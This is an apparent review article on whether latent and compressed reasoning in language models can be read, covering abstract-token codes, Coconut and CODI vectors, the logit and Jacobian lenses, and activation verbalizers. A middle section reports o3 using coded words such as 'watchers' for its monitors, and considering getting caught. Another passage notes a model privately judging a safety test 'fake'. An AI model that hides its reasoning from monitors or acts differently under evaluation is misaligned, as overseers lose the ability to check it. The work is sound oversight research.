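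The table compares the finished method with a version of the same model, Qwen3-8B, that had similar training but wrote its reasoning out.

| Test | Written reasoning | Tokens | Abstract tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several facts | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| AlpacaEval, general requests | 58.4% | 496 | 60.8% | 225 |
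| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

The paper's headline figure of 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens is 1,671 ÷ 144, but both numbers include answer tokens. This matters most for AIME, where the output averages 3,438 tokens. The abstract string can't exceed 128 tokens, so on average at least 3,310 must be ordinary text that follows it. Most of the output on the hardest problems is therefore still readable, and it may contain much of the working.

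### What the power law shows

By the end of training, a few abstract tokens were very common and most were rare, roughly following a power law. Token F was much more common than any other. Ramji and colleagues compare this distribution to Zipf's law in human languages and take it as a sign that the model has learned meaningful concepts and reuses them.

A power law is poor evidence of meaning, since random typing produces one too. Here, training could have produced it whatever the tokens meant. The model learns from strings it wrote, so a token with a small early lead appears in more of the rewarded strings, and training then makes it more common still. When the researchers skipped the first two phases and all the tokens started out equally common, the final frequencies fitted a power law less well. That result is compatible with either explanation, meaning or training. With only 64 tokens,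 many uneven distributions would also look roughly like a power law.

Knowing which tokens go with which subjects would be more informative. In the paper's examples, the string for a counting problem begins R, C, M, BA, Q, AD, and the string for an explanation of cryptography begins T, C, F, L, AD, AE. If, across thousands of prompts, M and Q appeared only in mathematics and T and F only in explanations, researchers would have a rough meaning for each. But a token that only labels the subject wouldn't show how the model solved the problem.

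### Is the message in the string?

These strings are hard to read mainly because the model also computes at each abstract token's position. It can use all the activations there to produce its answer, but the visible token shows only which of 64 options it chose.

In the first round of training, the researchers choose the visible tokens at random, so the written solution can influence the answer only through the activations at those tokens' positions. The number of tokens is a small exception, since longer steps tend to get more of them. Later the model generates its own tokens and could start to encode information in them, but the training doesn't require this.

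There is a simple limit on how much the string can hold:

maximum information = length × log₂ (vocabulary size).

A string of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 64 can carry at most 128 × 6 = 768 bits. At 1.5 bits per letter, that is about 510 letters of English, or roughly 100 words. The limit is lower if some tokens are more common than others. If the tokens followed Zipf's law exactly, each would carry at most 4.9 bits on average, and the whole string about 620. The activations can hold far more, but the limit still leaves room for a readable message, because 100 words are enough to outline the solution to many problems.

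Ramji and colleagues tested what happened on MATH-500 when they altered the strings.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens | 90.6% | 82.8% |
| Keep only the first 64 tokens | 90.8% | 87.1% |
| Keep only the first 48 | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Keep only the first 32 | 90.8% | 84.6% |

Once its tokens were shuffled, the model did no better than one trained to answer without reasoning, which scored 85.8%. This shows that order matters, and the researchers consider it compelling evidence that the model combines its tokens in a structured way. But each activation depends on the tokens before it, so shuffling also changes the activations, and it gives the model an input unlike any in its training. Cutting the string is just as ambiguous, because it removes both tokens and positions where the model can compute.

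The researchers also varied the vocabulary size from 1 to 512 tokens. A string of one repeated token can convey information only through its length, about 7 bits. Accuracy rose as the vocabulary grew to 64 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. This is the best evidence in the paper that the choice of token matters. However, a varied string might help even if it were the same for every prompt, because it could help the model compute different things at different positions.

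Replacing tokens would be more revealing, and the paper reports no test of that kind. Three versions would help to locate the message.

| Test | Result that would place the message in the string | Result that would place it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a string from another problem | Accuracy falls well below that of a model with no string | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Keep the string, but replace the activations at its positions with ones from another prompt | The answer hardly changes | The answer follows the new activations |
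| Stop the abstract tokens from drawing on the prompt | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls, even after retraining with this restriction |

The third test is the cleanest because the activations at those positions would depend only on the string. The answer could still draw on the prompt directly, so the test would measure what the string adds.

Researchers have made replacements of this kind in models that reason about images with latent vectors. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four designs and found that, in each, at least one uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly the same. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) replaced one model's latent vectors with random noise and gave another model the same vector at every step. Both changes had very little effect on the answers. These designs differ from IBM's in too many ways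 for the results to predict what the same replacements would do there, but they show that a model can score well without making much use of what its latent steps contain.

### Codes that come with a key

Other researchers have built codes with a link to ordinary language. In *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an encoder network turns each run of 16 text tokens into a vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest of 1,024 stored vectors. The code is the stored vector's position in the list. The encoder is trained together with a decoder network so that the decoder rebuilds the original 16 tokens as accurately as possible. A language model is then trained on solutions that begin with up to 16 codes and continue in ordinary text.

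Replacing part of the written reasoning with codes worked better than writing everything out. On seven mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9% with the mix of codes and text and 33.4% with full text, and its answers were about 10% shorter with the mix. When codes replaced all the written reasoning, the average dropped to 15.0%. Su and colleagues suggest that the text kept in the mix helps the model connect the codes to the language it already knows.

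They also say the decoder reduces the safety concerns about unreadable tokens, because it can turn the codes back into text. But it can't recover everything, because a code chosen from 1,024 carries at most 10 bits, while 16 tokens of English, about 12 words, contain around 90 bits. The decoder also receives the prompt. If the prompt asks how many days Mark must work to buy a bicycle, the decoder could write a plausible first step about Mark's savings from almost any code. Some of the decoded text may therefore be guessed from the prompt rather than recovered from the code. A researcher could measure this by giving the decoder the right prompt with random codes and checking how much the text changes.

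The decoder also learned what the codes mean from the encoder, but in use the language model chooses the codes. If a developer later rewarded the model only for correct answers, the model could start using a code differently while the decoder kept decoding it the old way.

In one version of the method in *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each latent vector is a mixture of the vectors of real tokens. An encoder reads a short run of reasoning, assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, keeps the few most likely tokens and averages their vectors, weighted by probability. A researcher can list the tokens in the mixture and their weights, such as 60% "subtract" and 40% "remaining". But the list gives no word order, so it might be the same for "10 minus 4" and "4 minus 10".

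Results from their main design, which compresses text into unrestricted vectors, suggest that some parts of reasoning are harder to compress than others. When they compressed random runs of two to five tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems, fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they left the numbers written out and compressed the words around them, accuracy was 51.8%. If this holds for other models, developers may have a practical reason to leave numbers visible. Numerals were among the first things scholars could read on the Linear B tablets, and they could be just as useful for reading compressed reasoning.

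### Comparing strings as Kober compared words

A researcher without a decoder could still use Kober's method of comparing related forms. Kober could only compare words found on surviving tablets, but the researcher can create related strings by changing one fact in the model's prompt, then look for the part of each string that changes with it.

The strings below are invented to illustrate the method, and real ones would be longer and messier. In the prompt, Anna has some boxes of 4 pens each, then gives away or buys 2 pens. The question is how many pens she has.

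| Prompt | Correct answer | Invented string |
|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes, gives away 2 | 10 | F C **M** R **T** |
| 5 boxes, gives away 2 | 18 | F C **Q** R **T** |
| 3 boxes, buys 2 | 14 | F C **M** R **L** |
| 5 boxes, buys 2 | 22 | ? |

M changes to Q when the number of boxes changes, and T changes to L when giving becomes buying. If these parts are independent, the fourth prompt should produce F C Q R L, and the researcher can write down this prediction before running it.

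Even if the prediction is correct, M could mean either the 3 boxes or the 12 pens in them. Two more prompts would distinguish these meanings. M should reappear with 6 boxes of 2 pens if it means 12, and with 3 boxes of 5 pens if it means 3. The distinction matters because 12 isn't in the original prompt, so a token that means 12 would be a step in the calculation rather than a number copied from the question.

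The researcher would then replace M with Q in the first string. If the answer moved from 10 towards 18, the model would be using the token. If it stayed at 10, the result would be unclear, since the model still has the prompt and may recompute the answer from it.

Real strings would be difficult to compare for at least two reasons. First, the model draws its tokens at random, so the same prompt produces different strings, and the researcher would need perhaps a hundred runs of each prompt to see which differences are consistent. Second, the researcher would have to compare 128 × 64 = 8,192 combinations of position and token. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 82 would seem to matter by chance, so only differences that recur with new prompts should count.

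The third difficulty is that a model's string may give the researcher no stable part to work from, which could make the method unusable. Kober's words had stems that stayed the same while the endings changed. Each abstract token, however, depends on the ones before it, so a single early difference might change the rest of the string. Some of the agents that Chaabouni and her colleagues studied also had codes whose symbols meant something only in combination. If a model's string is like that, changing one fact would change all of it.

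### When familiar words change their meaning

Reasoning in ordinary words can also turn into something like a code. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that used common words in odd ways. They found these words by comparing how often each one appeared in the chain of thought and in web text. Words like "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" stand out in this comparison. In a later example from o3's training, the model considers whether it might get caught using code and writes, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can guess the meaning from context.

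A familiar word with a new meaning is harder to notice. In March 2026 OpenAI described how o3's use of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" changed during training. The model rarely used these words at first. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading it, outside the situation described in the prompt. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot this. They also found the model using "Redwood", apparently from Redwood Research, in connection with deception, evaluation and alignment in general. Someone searching the chains of thought for "grader" or "evaluation" would have missed some of the most important passages.

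This doesn't mean that written reasoning is generally unreadable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a person could follow the reasoning of five models, including itself, on hard problems that the models had solved. The average scores were between 97.3% and 99.9%. The five did not include o3, and the test would probably miss a word like "watchers", which makes sense in a sentence even if the reader misunderstands it. Researchers also define legibility in different ways, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

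In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that training which rewards only the final answer doesn't limit how far a model's language can drift from human language, while training on a fixed set of written examples does limit it. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the best score a model could reach, and they conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance.

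Their second proof is weaker support for that conclusion than it seems, because of how they measure drift:

drift = Σ P log (P ÷ π),

where P is the probability of a particular chain and answer in human language, π is the probability the model gives it, and the result is averaged over prompts. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do but makes fewer mistakes. If it is wrong once in a thousand attempts, its drift is 0.37. If it is wrong once in a million, its drift is 1.06, and the figure keeps growing without limit as the errors disappear. So a model can have enormous drift while writing perfectly clear English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as a change in language.

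The experiments they cite are better evidence that making reasoning more readable can lower performance. Penalizing DeepSeek's R1-Zero model for mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning made the text more readable but lowered the model's performance. Jose (2025) found that removing unintelligible passages from other models' reasoning considerably reduced their accuracy, so at least some of those passages helped the models answer correctly.

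Sullivan and Koller's experiments showed more drift when a model had to learn a new kind of reasoning. Separate training runs also drifted in different ways, even with the same starting model and data. A glossary compiled for one model may therefore be wrong for the next version, and a second model trained on the same tasks may not be able to read the first one's reasoning either.

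## Can reasoning carried in vectors be read with existing tools?

Researchers have used existing tools to read arithmetic in the latent vectors of small Coconut and CODI models. In the clearest cases, a vector holds an intermediate result that the model would otherwise have written down, and replacing it with a vector that holds a different result can change the answer as predicted. But on some logic puzzles, the models hardly need their latent vectors, so reading the vectors wouldn't explain the answers.

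### The logit lens, probes and patching

A language model turns its last activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which a LessWrong writer known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same calculation to an activation from any layer. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, write it as

probabilities = softmax(U h),

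where *h* is the activation, *U* contains one vector for each token, and softmax is the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens: "8" with the vector (2, 0), "16" with (0, 2) and "the" with (1, 1). An activation of (3, 1) gives "8" a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, while "16" scores 2 and "the" scores 4. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 86.7% for "8", 1.6% for "16" and 11.7% for "the". The logit lens therefore reads this activation as "8".

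A linear probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher labels many activations, for instance by whether the model went on to answer correctly, and finds the weights that best predict the label from the numbers in the activation. Probes can detect properties that have no token of their own. But a successful probe, like a clear reading from the logit lens, shows only that the information is present. The model may never use it, just as the agents in Lowe and colleagues' experiments sent informative messages that had almost no effect on the listener.

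Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one problem, replaces an activation with one from a run on another problem, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

### Reading ROT-13 without the key

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried the logit lens on a code they had chosen. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so that "capital" becomes "pncvgny". They could check any reading against the true text, but their method did not use the key.

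At each position, they took the token that the logit lens ranked first. In the later middle layers, this was often the English word that the model was about to write in encoded form, and the match was best around layer 58. They removed repeated words and low-scoring tokens, then had a small language model turn the rest into a readable paragraph. For a question about the US president in 1905, the text before this rewriting step included "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". It later mentioned Roosevelt, New York and Albany, which all appeared in the encoded reasoning. At layer 40, the same method produced mostly fragments.

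A larger language model then graded how closely each paragraph matched the true reasoning. It scored paragraphs from layer 58 much higher than those from layer 40, and dropping the low-scoring tokens improved the paragraphs further. The small model may have supplied some of the content, since it probably knows where Roosevelt was born. A stricter test would use problems that the model being read got wrong and check whether its mistakes appear in the paragraphs.

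Fang and Marks did not need the key because the model's middle layers still represented the words in English. They could examine the stages that came before the output, whereas a decipherer sees only the finished signs.

### Intermediate results in CODI's vectors

In December 2025, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, applied these tools to a CODI model with 1 billion parameters. In one of their problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The solution has three steps:

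1. 3 + 5 = 8
2. 8 × 2 = 16
3. 8 + 16 = 24

They first checked whether latent reasoning helped the model. Comparing CODI with a model trained only to give answers would be unfair, because CODI also learns from written solutions. So they trained a single model that could answer directly, write out its reasoning, or use six latent steps, depending on the control tokens they gave it.

| Test | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
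|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| MultiArith, arithmetic problems | 67.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP, arithmetic problems | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

Latent reasoning was about as good as written reasoning on all three mathematics tests. It didn't help with everyday knowledge, but neither did writing.

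Cywinski and colleagues read the latent vectors on 1,000 problems, made by putting different numbers into 20 templates. In the team problem, the logit lens showed 8 in the third vector and 16 in the fifth, and these two vectors held the intermediate results in the other problems too. Most of the other readings were unclear. The final answer didn't appear in the vectors, because the written solutions used in training left out the last step. The intermediate results showed up strongly even when the model's answer was wrong, so a readable step doesn't guarantee that the rest of the calculation was correct.

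To find out whether the model used these numbers, the researchers replaced each latent vector with an average of vectors from other problems. If the other problems had the same intermediate results, accuracy didn't change. If they had different results, accuracy fell only when the researchers replaced the third or fifth vector.

They also tried to steer the answer by changing only the fifth vector. In the team problem, replacing the vector for 16 with one for 20 should produce the answer 8 + 20 = 28. Across their problems, the model gave the predicted answer much more often than it did with a random vector, but still not very often. The researchers note that the prompt still supported the original answer.

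They therefore blurred the numbers in the prompt by averaging its activations over 50 versions of the same problem with different numbers. With this prompt alone, the model was almost never right. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact prompt. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, while those from problems with different results didn't help. In this test, the vectors contributed little beyond the intermediate results, and the model often needed the prompt as well.

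### Finding a whole solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for complete solutions in Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. They first cut the latent reasoning short. On school mathematics, the models needed at least some of their latent vectors, but on two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, they nearly always gave the same answer without any. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps to settle on an answer.

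This was surprising because latent reasoning had seemed to help with these puzzles. On ProsQA, Coconut with GPT-2 scored 98.0%, while a model trained to answer directly scored 76.0%. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in all three ways, as Cywinski and colleagues had done, the advantage almost disappeared. Coconut did no better with latent vectors than without them, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Most of the earlier advantage probably came from training on written solutions.

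They therefore looked for solutions only in school mathematics. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each crossword and 5 on each sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The logit lens ranked 30 first in one of Coconut's latent vectors and 40 first in a later one. To find such solutions automatically, a program worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers each step needed appeared in earlier positions. The program considered the ten highest-ranked tokens at each position and ignored signs such as + and ×, which the vectors rarely contained.

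| What the program accepted | Coconut with GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid solution, with every number found in the vectors | 65% | 8% to 17% |
| Any valid solution, with some numbers taken from the question | 93% | 65% to 71% |

These figures are for problems the models answered correctly. As a control, the program searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. It found even the best of five random solutions only 2% to 8% of the time, so it can't find just any solution in ten tokens per vector. But the control is a little too easy, because a random solution's numbers are less likely to be in the question. A harder control would combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way, such as 10 × 8 and 5 × 3.

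When the model answered incorrectly, the program found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. The gap between right and wrong answers calls for some caution, because the search starts by looking for the correct answer, which was among the model's ten most likely tokens for only about half of the wrong answers.

The second method doesn't require the solution. The program takes the highest-ranked whole number in a latent vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In Carmen's problem, for example, 40 could be 5 × 8, or the earlier result 30 plus the 10 from the question. If Carmen solves 9 sudokus instead of 8, the first calculation would give 45 and the second would still give 40. The program changes a number in the prompt, runs the model again and checks which result appears. It does this three times for each proposed step.

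In 460 suitable problems, the program found and verified a full solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2 when each step needed only one successful prediction out of three. This rate fell to 84% when each step needed two and 67% when it needed all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so failure to find a solution could be a sign that an answer is wrong. Coconut was up to 49 points less readable with Llama than with GPT-2, but CODI's results barely changed.

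This is stronger evidence than a plausible reading, because the researcher makes a prediction that could fail. But the method changes the prompt rather than editing the vector directly, so it shows that the vector tracks a certain step, not that the model uses the vector. For CODI, the patching by Cywinski and colleagues provides evidence that the model does use its vectors.

### Readable numbers in models without latent feedback

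Readable numbers also appear in models that don't feed their activations back. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model on Coconut's training schedule but used fixed, learned tokens in place of latent vectors. Its activations contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. A model trained only on written reasoning also showed a pattern that alternated from step to step, which other researchers had taken as a sign of CODI's method. The numbers may therefore come from training on worked solutions, regardless of what the model does with its latent steps.

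The researchers then removed the latent steps to see how much each model depended on them. All the models used GPT-2.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with a disrupted training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

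Removing the steps is a crude test, because a model may have another way to reach the answer when they are missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore also used patching. They ran a model on one problem, then copied activations from that run into a run on a problem with a different answer, and measured

recovery = 1 − (difference after patching ÷ difference before patching),

where the difference is between the patched model's output probabilities and those of the original run. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original output, and 0 means that it had no effect. On the logic puzzles, patching the latent vectors restored nothing. On arithmetic, patching all of them together worked better than patching anything else in both Coconut and CODI.

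Even on the logic puzzles, the vectors had some influence. Some of Coconut's answers changed when Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the parts of a vector to which the answer was most sensitive. They conclude that the influence of latent vectors varies in degree, and that researchers should measure it before interpreting what the vectors contain.

### Do latent vectors search many paths at once?

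Latent reasoning might have an advantage over written reasoning because a vector could in principle hold several possibilities at once, while a written step commits the model to one token. In a puzzle like those in ProsQA, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A written chain has to try either wug or zug first. Coconut's developers suggested that a latent vector could hold both, and that the model explored all the paths together, one step at a time (breadth-first search). Their main evidence was that the logit lens showed several candidates in the early vectors and fewer in the later ones.

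That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues that removing the latent vectors from four fine-tuned Coconut models lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Their readings also showed the final answer dominating from the start, whereas in a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step came first and the answer dominated only at the end. Aswal and colleagues found the supposed search pattern in their model with fixed tokens, too. The pattern reversed in the Coconut model with the disrupted schedule, even though that model still fed its vectors back as input.

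Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got different results with small networks that they trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles.

| Model | With latent vectors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuned SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The networks trained from scratch clearly depended on their latent vectors, which gave the correct next step the highest probability but also gave a good deal to its neighbours. A parallel search would produce this pattern, but so could uncertainty about which step is correct, without the network following each candidate any further.

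Ordinary pretraining may discourage models from keeping several possibilities open. When the researchers gave Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model, equal mixtures of several tokens as input, its last layers narrowed to very few tokens, while those of a network with random parameters did not. This tendency grew gradually during Pythia's pretraining.

The best evidence for parallel paths in a language model comes from *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025), which uses a different training method from Coconut's and mathematics problems with several valid solutions. It reports that the vectors spread their support over three or four solutions on average. Different solutions to one problem often share numbers, though, so a vector that holds one number might seem to support more than one path. Still, Coconut's results on logic puzzles don't rule out parallel reasoning in a model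 trained differently. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) had to modify Coconut before studying its search, because the original model's reasoning pattern collapsed in use.

### Larger Coconut and CODI models

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Chang, Bai and colleagues extended the analysis to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map, a single matrix, to convert latent vectors into the activations the model produces at the end of each written step. The map brought the two much closer together. The logit lens's top choice was also a correct token from the written step 38% of the time. Chang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written steps.

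Their interventions support a more modest conclusion.

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one associated with the answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector to make the right answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Replace all latent vectors with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

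About nine in ten answers stayed the same with no latent vectors. The two targeted edits show that early vectors can influence the answer, but the researchers designed both edits to push the model towards a chosen answer, so they don't show what the vectors already contained. In the last two rows, written reasoning from another problem changed nearly every answer, while latent vectors from another problem changed very few. The latent vectors did move the model towards the other problem's answer more often than the written reasoning did (48.3% of cases compared with 30.0%), but rarely far enough to change its answer.

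Chang and colleagues also used their findings to edit vectors during normal operation. This consistently improved accuracy across three models and four tests, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

### The wrong lens for a layer

Looped models pose another difficulty, because their activations may change format within each loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model with two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing ones. The study used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes an activation through the two closing layers before converting it into tokens.

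The logit lens and the coda lens gave very different readings of the same activation. In an arithmetic problem, after the fourth repeated layer, the logit lens showed "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens showed 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first repeated layer, only the logit lens showed numbers. Someone using just one lens could have concluded that half of these activations had nothing to do with arithmetic.

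Lu and colleagues then used the most readable layer for each lens to look for step-by-step reasoning. For a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, they expected 6 to become prominent first and 7 later. Instead, both rose together during the first few loops, with the final answer slightly ahead. The order often reversed around the sixth loop, which they couldn't explain. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but didn't rule it out. Huginn may have been too weak for this test, since it got only 19% of such problems right. On GSM8K, it scored less than 5% without written reasoning, however many loops it used.

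### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced a lens that corrects for changes of format in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. The Jacobian lens measures how an activation affects what the model is likely to write. If researchers change one number in an activation very slightly, the last-layer activations at that position and all later ones change slightly too. A table of these effects, with a row for each number in the last-layer activation and a column for each number in the earlier one, is called a Jacobian matrix. Averaging the matrix over many positions and 1,000 varied texts gives

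J = average of ∂h′/∂h,

where *h* is the earlier activation and *h′* is a last-layer activation at the same or a later position. Each layer has its own *J*. The reading is then

probabilities = softmax(U J h),

apart from a rescaling step before *U*. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* changes nothing.

In the earlier example with three tokens, suppose one middle layer stores the two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3). The logit lens would wrongly decode this as "16". A *J* that swaps the numbers turns it back into (3, 1), which correctly decodes as "8". The averaging matters because the effect in a single text reflects both the activation's general meaning and whatever the model is doing in that text.

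The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary model without latent vectors. When they asked it how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 similar questions. When the larger Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. The lens also showed judgments that the models hadn't written down, such as "fake" during a safety test.

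These readable directions account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but much of its reasoning depends on them. The researchers suppressed the ten strongest directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the heaviest suppression, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider, fell to nearly zero. The model also became much worse at analogies, translation and writing sonnets. It remained fluent, though, and did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working, which suggests that the written steps served some of the same function as the suppressed directions.

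The lens can miss information that the model uses routinely. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but the lens's reading showed no line lengths. Swapping the directions that represent different lengths did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model for the length, numbers appeared in the reading, and the same swap changed the answer. An overseer could therefore miss a well-practised calculation that affects what the model does.

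The basic version also has directions only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write may not show up, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. The output is a list of words without grammar, so it can include "spider" and "legs" but doesn't show how they are related. A convincing list can also be misleading. Aswal and colleagues mention a case in which the lens suggested that a model was following a certain strategy, but changing the relevant directions didn't support this. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words, could in principle write full sentences, but iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe one for CODI whose readings were mostly coherent but wrong.

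### Looped models under newer tests

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports more encouraging results for Huginn than Lu and colleagues did. On riddles with an unstated answer, a concept that appeared by the second or third loop stayed readable through all 16. But each version of the lens could read only the one or two loops before the point it was fitted for. In Ouro, ByteDance's looped model, concepts didn't survive the boundary between one loop and the next, and the model worked them out again each time. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) likewise found that a Jacobian lens fitted across several of Ouro's loops failed at the boundaries.

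The simple logit lens works well at the end of each Ouro loop because training required the model to be able to produce a token there. Its top token matched the model's final one 60% to 92% of the time. Developers can evidently make a looped model easier to read by training it to produce usable output after every loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also found that ordinary models converted into looped ones kept much the same stages of processing, while Huginn showed no recognizable stages.

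Overseers may not always need a full reading. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of a version of Ouro to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Probes trained on the second or third loop worked just as well on the fourth, so the model seems to keep this information in a stable form even though particular concepts appear and disappear.

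The strongest evidence that a looped model uses readable steps comes from patching. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), a model had to follow a chain of ten linked facts. Researchers used probes to find the part of an activation that represented the current link, then replaced it with the corresponding part from another chain. When they did this in the second to fifth loops, the model gave the answer they predicted in 79% to 97% of cases. When the replacement came from a different chain but represented the same link, the answer mostly stayed the same. Cywinski and colleagues had made the same two comparisons with CODI, but changed the answer much less often.

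### Why these codes may be unusually easy

All the Coconut and CODI models described here learned from step-by-step written solutions, so their codes may have stayed close to written language. Cywinski and colleagues suspect that learning to reason in words and in vectors at the same time tends to make the two kinds of reasoning similar, and that a model trained purely by reinforcement learning could develop much stranger vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give a similar warning about models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Fang and Marks's model was tied even more closely to English, because it had reasoned in English before they taught it the code.

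The networks that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch had never seen English, but they don't avoid the problem entirely. Their training required them to name each successive point on the correct path, so they too learned the steps a person would take.

The tasks also suit the tools because most intermediate results are small numbers with their own tokens, and the researcher can work them out beforehand. Longer problems may be harder even for models with this training. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found the intermediate results in tasks with fewer than three steps. Cywinski and colleagues used only problems with two intermediate results, and they leave open whether the same methods would work on abstract reasoning without numbers.

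## Can a language model translate activations into English?

An activation verbalizer can write full sentences about an activation, whereas the Jacobian lens can only list words. The sentences usually relate to the right subject, but many of their details are false. They have revealed things that a model never wrote down, but they rarely explain coherently how it solved a problem, and a good guesser could have produced much of their content.

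### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced a way to train a verbalizer without telling it what most activations mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the target, the model they wanted to read. One copy became the verbalizer and the other the reconstructor. Each round of training has four steps:

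1. The target reads some text, and the researchers save its activation at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the activation, and predicts what the activation was.
4. Training adjusts both models to make the prediction more accurate.

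The quantity they minimise, the loss, is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

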